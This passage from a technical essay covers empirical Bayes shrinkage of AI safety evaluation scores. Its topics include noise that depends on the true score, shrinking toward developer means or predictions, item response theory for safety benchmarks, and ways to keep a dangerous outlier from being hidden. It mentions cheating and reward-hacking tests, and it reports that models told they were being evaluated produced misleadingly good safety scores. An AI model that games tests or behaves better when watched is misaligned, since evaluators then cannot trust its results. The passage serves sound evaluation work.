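These errors affect A less than they affect individual models. For independent runs, y(1 − y)/n is on average only slightly too low, at (n − 1)/n times the true noise variance, and dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects it. But a model that has no failures by luck gets a reliability of 1, so its score isn't shrunk at all. An evaluator can avoid this by using the average noise variance for models with equal numbers of runs, or by using the beta-binomial model.

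### When the noise depends on the true score

Standard empirical Bayes assumes that a score's noise level is independent of the true score. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen, Econometrica, 2026) calls this assumption precision independence and shows how much worse the estimates can get when it is false.

Chen's data contain estimates of how well children from poor families in each US Census tract do as adults. Tracts with fewer poor families have noisier estimates, and poor children there tend to do better. Standard shrinkage pulls these noisy estimates toward the overall average, which is too low for them. It ranked a tract in Englewood, New Jersey, above one in East Richmond, California, even though the East Richmond tract's raw estimate was about 5 points higher and tracts with estimates about as noisy as East Richmond's also tended to do better.

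Chen's method, CLOSE, lets both the mean and the spread of the true scores depend on the noise level:

θ = m(σ) + s(σ) × τ

Here m(σ) is the average true score at noise level σ and s(σ) is the standard deviation. In this formula τ is a standardized true score, with mean 0 and variance 1. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate m(σ) from the average observed score at each noise level, and s²(σ) by subtracting σ² from the variance of the observed scores at that level.
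2. Subtract m(σ) from each score and divide by s(σ), then estimate the distribution of τ from the results.
3. Calculate each posterior mean and convert it back to the original scale.

Chen tested CLOSE in simulations based on 15 measures of how the children did, scoring each method on a scale where 0% meant no improvement over the raw estimates and 100% meant the accuracy of someone who knew the true prior. The median score was 31% for standard shrinkage with a bell-curve prior, 50% for a method that used a flexible prior but still assumed precision independence, and 86% for CLOSE. For four of the 15 measures, standard shrinkage was less accurate than the raw estimates. When the methods could also use information such as a tract's poverty rate, the median was 72% for standard shrinkage and 95% for CLOSE.

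Chen also used the real data to select the best third of tracts in each area. At the median, CLOSE improved on standard shrinkage by 2.6 times as much as standard shrinkage improved on the raw estimates. In *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics*, Ignatiadis and Kankanala (2026) reanalysed the tracts with a method that also allows for uncertainty about m(σ), s(σ) and the prior. Their estimates were similar, but the ranking of the two tracts became much less certain.

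Failure rates automatically violate precision independence, because their noise variance, p(1 − p)/n, depends on p. Chen mentions a remedy, which is to shrink arcsin(√y) instead of y. On that scale the noise variance is about 1/(4n) whatever the failure rate. For the 12 Gray Swan scores, this gives GPT-6.2 Astra an estimate of about 1.0%, compared with 0.8% on the percentage scale and 1.6% on the log-odds scale. The 1/(4n) approximation is still rough for a model with only one or two failures.

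The transformation does not help if evaluators run longer tests on models they already suspect. CLOSE can allow for this, and an evaluator can also stretch its results. With λ(σ) = s²(σ)/(s²(σ) + σ²), the constrained estimate is

m(σ) + √λ(σ) × (y − m(σ))

This restores the right spread at each noise level, but only if the evaluator can estimate m(σ) and s(σ). Chen had data for every Census tract in the 20 largest US commuting areas. With twenty AI models, an evaluator might be able to estimate separate averages for long and short tests, but could hardly estimate separate variances as well. Giving every model the same number of runs avoids the problem.

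## What to shrink toward: all models, similar models or other test results

Most of the calculations so far shrink a model's score toward the average of every model in the table. But evaluators usually know something about a model before they test it, such as who developed it and how it did on other tests. Estimates that use this knowledge can be much more accurate, but they can also hide the fact that a model is an exception.

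### When the overall mean is a fair target

Shrinking toward the overall mean treats the models as exchangeable, which means that before seeing any scores, an evaluator has no reason to expect different results from different models. James and Stein's result on total error holds without this assumption, but a target that reflects real differences between models can lower the error further.

In the AISI cheating data, the three OpenAI models average 12.7% and the two Anthropic models average 8.4%. The squared distances of the five scores from their developers' averages sum to about 4.5. Dividing by three (five scores minus two averages) gives a variance of 1.5, which is less than the noise variance of 2.05. The estimated true variance among one developer's models is therefore zero, so each score is shrunk all the way to its developer's average. James and Stein's formula, adjusted for two averages,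 instead removes 45% of each score's distance from that average.

| Model | Observed score | Toward overall mean | Toward developer's mean, subtraction | Toward developer's mean, James and Stein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 13.1% | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 12.1% | 12.7% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 11.3% | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 9.7% | 8.4% | 8.8% |
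| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 8.8% | 8.4% | 8.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7's score rises by 0.6 points when shrunk toward the overall mean but falls when shrunk toward Anthropic's mean.

Five scores are too few to show which target is better. If the developer made no difference, the two Claude models would still have the two lowest scores by chance one time in ten. The standard deviation among one developer's models could also be as high as 4.3 points. In Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a Google average would have been a poor estimate of any one model's score.

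A developer's average is most useful when a model is new and its test is short. Suppose true failure rates across the market average 11%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and one careful developer's models average 6%, with a standard deviation of 2. The developer's new model fails 5 of 50 runs. In the beta-binomial model, the market prior adds 38 imaginary runs with 4.2 failures, which gives an estimate of 10.4%. The developer prior adds 140 imaginary runs with 8.4 failures, which gives 7.1%. If the new model is typical of this developer, the expected squared error is about 3.4 squared percentage points with the developer prior and 15 with the market prior.

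### Shrinking toward a prediction

A developer's average is a simple kind of prediction. More generally, let x stand for what evaluators know about a model beforehand and m(x) for the true score they would predict from it. The posterior mean becomes

m(x) + λ(y − m(x))

where λ is still A/(A + σ²), but A is now the variance of the true scores around the prediction. A good prediction makes A small, so the estimate relies on it more.

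*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a medical example. Doctors measured the kidney function of 157 healthy volunteers and found that it declined with age. The only 55-year-old scored −0.01, but a straight line fitted to all the volunteers predicted −1.46 at that age. With a noise variance of 1, James and Stein's formula estimates the volunteer's true score at about −0.45, roughly a third of the way from the measurement to the line.

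The prediction does not have to be a straight line. Ignatiadis and Wager (2019), in *Covariate-Powered Empirical Bayes Estimation*, allow any prediction method, including machine learning. Their procedure splits the units into two halves:

1. Fit the prediction m(x) on one half.
2. In the other half, average the squared distances between the observed scores and the predictions, and subtract the noise variance. This gives A, with zero replacing any negative result.
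3. Shrink the scores in that second half toward their predictions.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

The A in step 2 includes the prediction's own errors, so poor predictions make A large and keep the estimates close to the observed scores. Ignatiadis and Wager prove that if the noise is normal with the same known variance for every unit, the estimates have a lower expected total error than the raw scores, even if x is useless. The proof requires at least five units in each half, so it could cover a table of ten models but not AISI's five models.

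They tested the method on crime rates in 2,118 US communities by estimating each rate from a sample of 200 people and comparing it with the full figure. Shrinking toward the overall mean gave 18% less squared error than using the raw rates, and shrinking toward predictions from census and police data gave 32% less. With 500 people per community, the reductions were 7% and 15%. The predictions alone were much less accurate than the raw rates.

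In a second test, on film ratings, ordinary shrinkage raised the estimates for many films that were labelled both horror and science fiction and had few ratings, because it pulled them toward the average for all films. Films with both labels tend to get low ratings, and the new method lowered their estimates. Shrinking toward the mean of all AI models could likewise raise the score of a new model from a developer whose models tend to score poorly.

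Shrinking toward predictions also changes how much spread an evaluator needs to restore. The variance of the true scores is the variance of the predictions plus A, and shrinkage reduces only the second part. To match the variance, an evaluator should therefore stretch each shrunken score's distance from its own prediction, which gives m(x) + √λ(y − m(x)). The corrected score for the careful developer's new model is 8.1%.

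Dividing models into smaller groups leaves fewer for estimating each target. *Nonparametric empirical Bayes biomarker imputation and estimation* (2023) warns that splitting the data by a yes-or-no characteristic makes each group's prior less precise, and suggests that one flexible prior may work better when the groups are small. Few developers have enough comparable models for a separate estimate of A, so a table of twenty models might support a separate average for each developer, with one shared variance A.

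### Using a model's other results

AI evaluators already use shrinkage, often without involving other models. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) estimated how accurately four small language models answered questions on particular topics. They shrank each model's score on a topic toward a machine-learning prediction based on the model, the task, the wording of the questions and the model's confidence.

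They drew small samples from each dataset 1,000 times and treated the results on the full dataset as the truth. On multiple-choice questions, shrinkage reduced squared error by an average of 30% compared with the raw scores and 20% compared with the predictions alone. When every topic had the same number of questions, the typical reduction compared with the raw scores was 19% with 10 questions per topic and 14% with 50. On one set of text-generation tasks where the raw scores were already precise, shrinkage raised the error by 60%.

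The predictions differed between models but hardly varied between tasks for the same model, so the method mostly pulled a model's score on a topic toward that model's general level. Fogliato and colleagues measured squared error and the coverage and width of confidence intervals, but did not check whether the estimates varied as much as the true accuracies.

Shrinking a model's score toward its own other results can also mislead. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 reasoning models on four mathematics competitions with 30 questions each. Every model answered every question 80 times with random sampling and once with greedy decoding (temperature 0). The paper counted the greedy answer as prior evidence, which pulled each model's sampled score toward its greedy score. It then compared rankings from one sampled answer per question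 with the ranking from all 80.

| Competition | Agreement between greedy and 80-sample rankings | Change in accuracy of the one-sample ranking | Fall in its variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrUMO'25 | 0.768 | +0.049 | 52% |
| AIME'24 | 0.739 | +0.020 | 42% |
| AIME'25 | 0.660 | +0.008 | 17% |
| HMMT'25 | 0.635 | −0.022 | 16% |

The first two columns of figures use Kendall's tau, and the last is the fall in tau's standard deviation across samples. The prior made every ranking more stable, but it made the ranking less accurate on HMMT, the hardest competition and the one where greedy and sampled answers disagreed most. With all four competitions combined, the prior lowered agreement with the 80-sample ranking from 0.865 to 0.786. A stable ranking can therefore be wrong in the same way each time. Hariri and colleagues recommend using a small pilot sample to check that greedy and sampled results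 agree before adopting this prior.

This kind of shrinkage can reorder models even when all the scores are equally noisy, because each score moves toward its own target. Hariri and colleagues evaluated only the rankings, so their results do not show whether the estimates had the right spread.

### Using other models' results

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical framework that AISI developed for evaluations with several layers, such as questions within benchmarks within subject areas. One example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. The statistical model pulls each benchmark result toward the same AI model's average for that subject area, each subject average toward the AI model's overall level, and that level toward the average of the two AI models.

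With 257 to 3,498 questions per benchmark, the estimates stayed close to the raw scores. On one coding benchmark, the 95% intervals were 34 to 40% for Claude and 47 to 53% for GPT-4o, and ordinary significance tests also found a clear difference.

The prior would matter much more in a short test. It gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation between AI models is below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 2 percentage points at a failure rate of 11%. That is slightly less than the estimate for the AISI cheating data. Gray Swan's scores had a standard deviation of 1.6 on the log-odds scale, eight times as large as 0.2. An evaluator who copied the example's prior for a short safety test would therefore shrink large differences too much.

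Luettgau and colleagues also analysed 11,650 attempts by four AI models at 165 agent tasks, with about ten attempts at each task. The AI models usually solved a task every time or never. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success probability, fitted these results better than a plain binomial model. Luettgau and colleagues judged the fit by predictive accuracy and did not compare the spread of their estimates with known true values.

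The largest study here of safety scores themselves uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability together with the difficulty of each question. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study with two AISI co-authors, applied it to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. For each benchmark, the probability that a model gives the safe answer to question j is

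1/(1 + exp(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)))

Here θ is the model's ability on an unbounded scale, not its failure rate. The difficulty bⱼ is the ability at which a model passes the question half the time, and aⱼ measures how sharply the question separates models above and below that level. All the models' answers help estimate aⱼ and bⱼ. A standard normal prior pulls each model's estimated ability toward zero, the average for the whole group.

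The researchers tested short versions of the benchmarks on models they had left out when choosing the questions. On three benchmarks, about ten questions, chosen one at a time to suit the model, predicted scores with 18 to 34% less error than ten random questions. The rank correlation with the full benchmarks was 0.92 to 0.94. A fixed 25-question test of truthfulness reached only 0.83.

The study reports the size of the errors and the rank correlations but not the spread of the predictions. Predictions that minimize squared error have a spread equal to that of the actual scores multiplied by the correlation between the two. If the ordinary correlations were similar to the rank correlations, the predictions would have about 7% too little spread for the three benchmarks and 17% too little for truthfulness.

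The study also shows which test results could serve as targets for others. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. If a model had already been tested on all of SORRY-Bench, an evaluator could shrink its score on a short HarmBench test toward the score predicted from that result. If the short test had a reliability of 0.5, the squared error would be about a third of that from shrinking toward the overall mean, provided the correlation also held for new models. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal, so it would hardly help predict it. Both refusal benchmarks had strong negative correlations with a test of whether models answer harmless requests, so using a plain average of all three as the target would partly cancel the useful information.

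### How pooling can hide a dangerous model

Each of these methods assumes that a new result probably resembles earlier ones. But if the careful developer's next model fails 10 of 50 runs instead of 5, its raw failure rate is 20%, and shrinking toward the developer's mean reduces that to 9.7%, below a limit of 15%. Stretching the estimate raises it only to 13.2%, still below the limit. Shrinking toward the market mean gives 16.1%, which is above it. Someone using the developer's mean could therefore clear a dangerous model, even though that target was more accurate for an ordinary one.

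The developer's record also lowers the new model's estimated score before anyone knows whether the lower score is accurate. Luettgau and colleagues suggest using results from the same developer or model family as prior knowledge, and even predicting a model's capabilities before testing it. This is reasonable when successive models are alike, but a new training method could make earlier results irrelevant.

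A change from a model's past behaviour can be important evidence. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which made their safety scores misleadingly good. When the instruction applied to the whole test, comparing a 40-question result with the model's earlier ability detected 84% of these runs. Shrinking the new result toward the old one would have treated part of the change as noise.

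If a model is a random draw from the group, a raw score of 20% on a short test is often bad luck, and shrinking scores toward the group mean lowers the average error. But Fogliato and colleagues warn that evaluators who care about only some of the estimates should not minimize the average error over all of them. A regulator looking for dangerous models is one such evaluator.

### Ways to protect an outlier

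With a bell-curve prior, the pull toward the mean grows in proportion to a score's distance from it, without limit. Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, recommend priors with heavier tails, which give exceptional cases a higher probability. They compare a bell curve with a double exponential distribution, whose tails fall more slowly, and a Cauchy distribution, whose tails fall more slowly still.

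Suppose the noise and a bell-curve prior have equal variances. Suppose also that double exponential and Cauchy priors are scaled so that the middle half of each covers the same range as the middle half of the bell curve. A score six standard errors from the mean would move toward it by 3.0 standard errors under the bell curve, 1.0 under the double exponential and 0.4 under the Cauchy. At twelve standard errors, the figures would be 6.0, 1.0 and 0.2. For scores far from the mean, the pull levels off under the double exponential and fades toward zero under the Cauchy. Widening the bell curve would instead weaken the pull on every score by the same proportion.

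Pericchi and Pérez reanalysed the 18 batting averages and found that heavy-tailed priors shrank the extreme players less and lowered the prediction error by up to 7%. But a heavy-tailed prior such as the Cauchy has no finite variance, so constrained estimates have no population variance to match. With that prior, an evaluator could only stretch the scores to match an estimate of the variance among the models in the table.

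For failure counts, an evaluator can get a heavier tail by mixing two priors. Suppose a new model from the careful developer has a 90% chance of resembling its predecessors and a 10% chance of resembling a random model on the market. After 5 failures in 50 runs, the estimate is 7.5%, close to the 7.1% from the developer prior alone. After 10 failures, the estimate rises to 13.8%, and the probability that the model does not resemble its predecessors is 64%. That probability may be more useful to a regulator than the estimate, though it depends on the initial choice of 10%.

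A simpler option is a limited-translation estimate, which caps how far shrinkage can move a score. With a cap of one standard error, the model that failed 10 runs gets an estimated failure rate of 14.3%.

| Estimate | 5 failures in 50 runs | 10 failures in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Toward market mean | 10.4% | 16.1% |
| Toward developer's mean | 7.1% | 9.7% |
| Toward developer's mean, stretched | 8.1% | 13.2% |
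| Mixture of developer and market priors | 7.5% | 13.8% |
| Toward developer's mean, moved at most one standard error | 7.1% | 14.3% |

Efron and Morris calculated that, in the baseball data, James and Stein's formula could give a single player an expected squared error as high as 4.60 times that of the raw average. Such a limit, set at 0.68 standard errors, lowered this worst case to 1.52 times and kept 80% of the overall reduction in error. With the limit, Roberto Clemente's estimated average was .351, and he went on to hit .346.

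But the same limit made the estimate worse for Thurman Munson, who hit only .178 at first and .316 afterwards. His error was the largest under every method, and the limit raised it from 1.08 standard errors with full shrinkage to 1.49. Limiting the movement helps when an extreme score is real but does harm when it is mostly luck. The limit also allows large movements in short tests, because the standard error is large. In the table above, the one-standard-error limit still leaves the dangerous model below 15%.

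Evaluators can also publish the raw score and the number of runs beside the shrunken score. A reader who sees "10 failures in 50 runs, 20% raw, 9.7% after using the developer's record" can tell that the estimate depends heavily on that record. A model drawn from the developer's usual range would fail 10 or more of 50 runs in about one test in 250, so such a result should prompt a longer test. If the true rate is 20%, another 450 runs would bring the estimate to about 17%, even if it is still shrunk toward the developer's mean. Publishing both scores makes a table harder to read, but it is the safest of these protections because it does not depend on a choice of tail or limit.

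### Testing the correction with 80 attempts per task

None of these four AI evaluation studies compared the spread of its estimates with the true spread, but the design that Hariri and colleagues used could do so. The 80 answers to each question give a nearly noise-free score, which can stand in for the true one. An evaluator could apply the design to a safety benchmark in five steps:

1. Run every model 80 times on every task.
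2. Choose a few attempts per task at random as a short test, and use the remaining attempts to calculate a reference score for each model.
3. Calculate posterior means and variance-constrained estimates from the short test alone.
4. Compare the raw scores and both sets of estimates with the reference scores on squared error, variance and the number of models above a limit.
5. Repeat with other random choices of attempts and with smaller groups of models.

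The reference should exclude the short test, because shared attempts would make the raw scores look too accurate. The reference scores also contain some noise, so the evaluator should subtract the variance of that noise before comparing spreads.

The table gives theoretical predictions for 20 models and 30 tasks, assuming a mean failure rate of 11%, a true standard deviation of 2.1 points and independent runs. The figures for posterior means also assume that μ and A are known.

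| | 1 attempt per task | 10 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (λ) | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Standard deviation of raw scores | 6.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Standard deviation of posterior means | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Chance that the estimate of A is zero | 39% | 1% |

Variance-constrained estimates should have a standard deviation near 2.1 points in both columns. But with one attempt per task, the evaluator would often estimate A as zero and have nothing to stretch. The evaluator also could not separate a model's randomness from differences between tasks, so the short tests should include at least two attempts per task.

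Hariri and colleagues repeated their analysis on 1,000 random groups of 5, 10 and 15 models. Doing the same here would test the correction on tables smaller than any in the education simulations, where the smallest trials had 25 sites. If the constrained estimates missed the reference variance by more than the posterior means did, evaluators would have good reason not to use them for tables of that size.

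The researchers could run this check on their mathematics results without new tests, but a safety version would be expensive. Testing each of 20 models 80 times on each of AISI's 95 tasks would take 152,000 runs, compared with 2,375 for the five models. Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task in some agent benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars, so it would be more practical to start with short requests that a model either refuses or answers.

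The item response data would allow an easier check on real safety scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues already compared results on random sets of questions with full benchmark scores. They could also take random groups of five or twenty models, calculate constrained estimates from 30 random HarmBench questions, and compare the variance of those estimates with that of the scores on all 296 questions. Each model answered each question only once, at temperature 0, so this would test the correction for noise from the choice of questions but not for variation between repeated runs.
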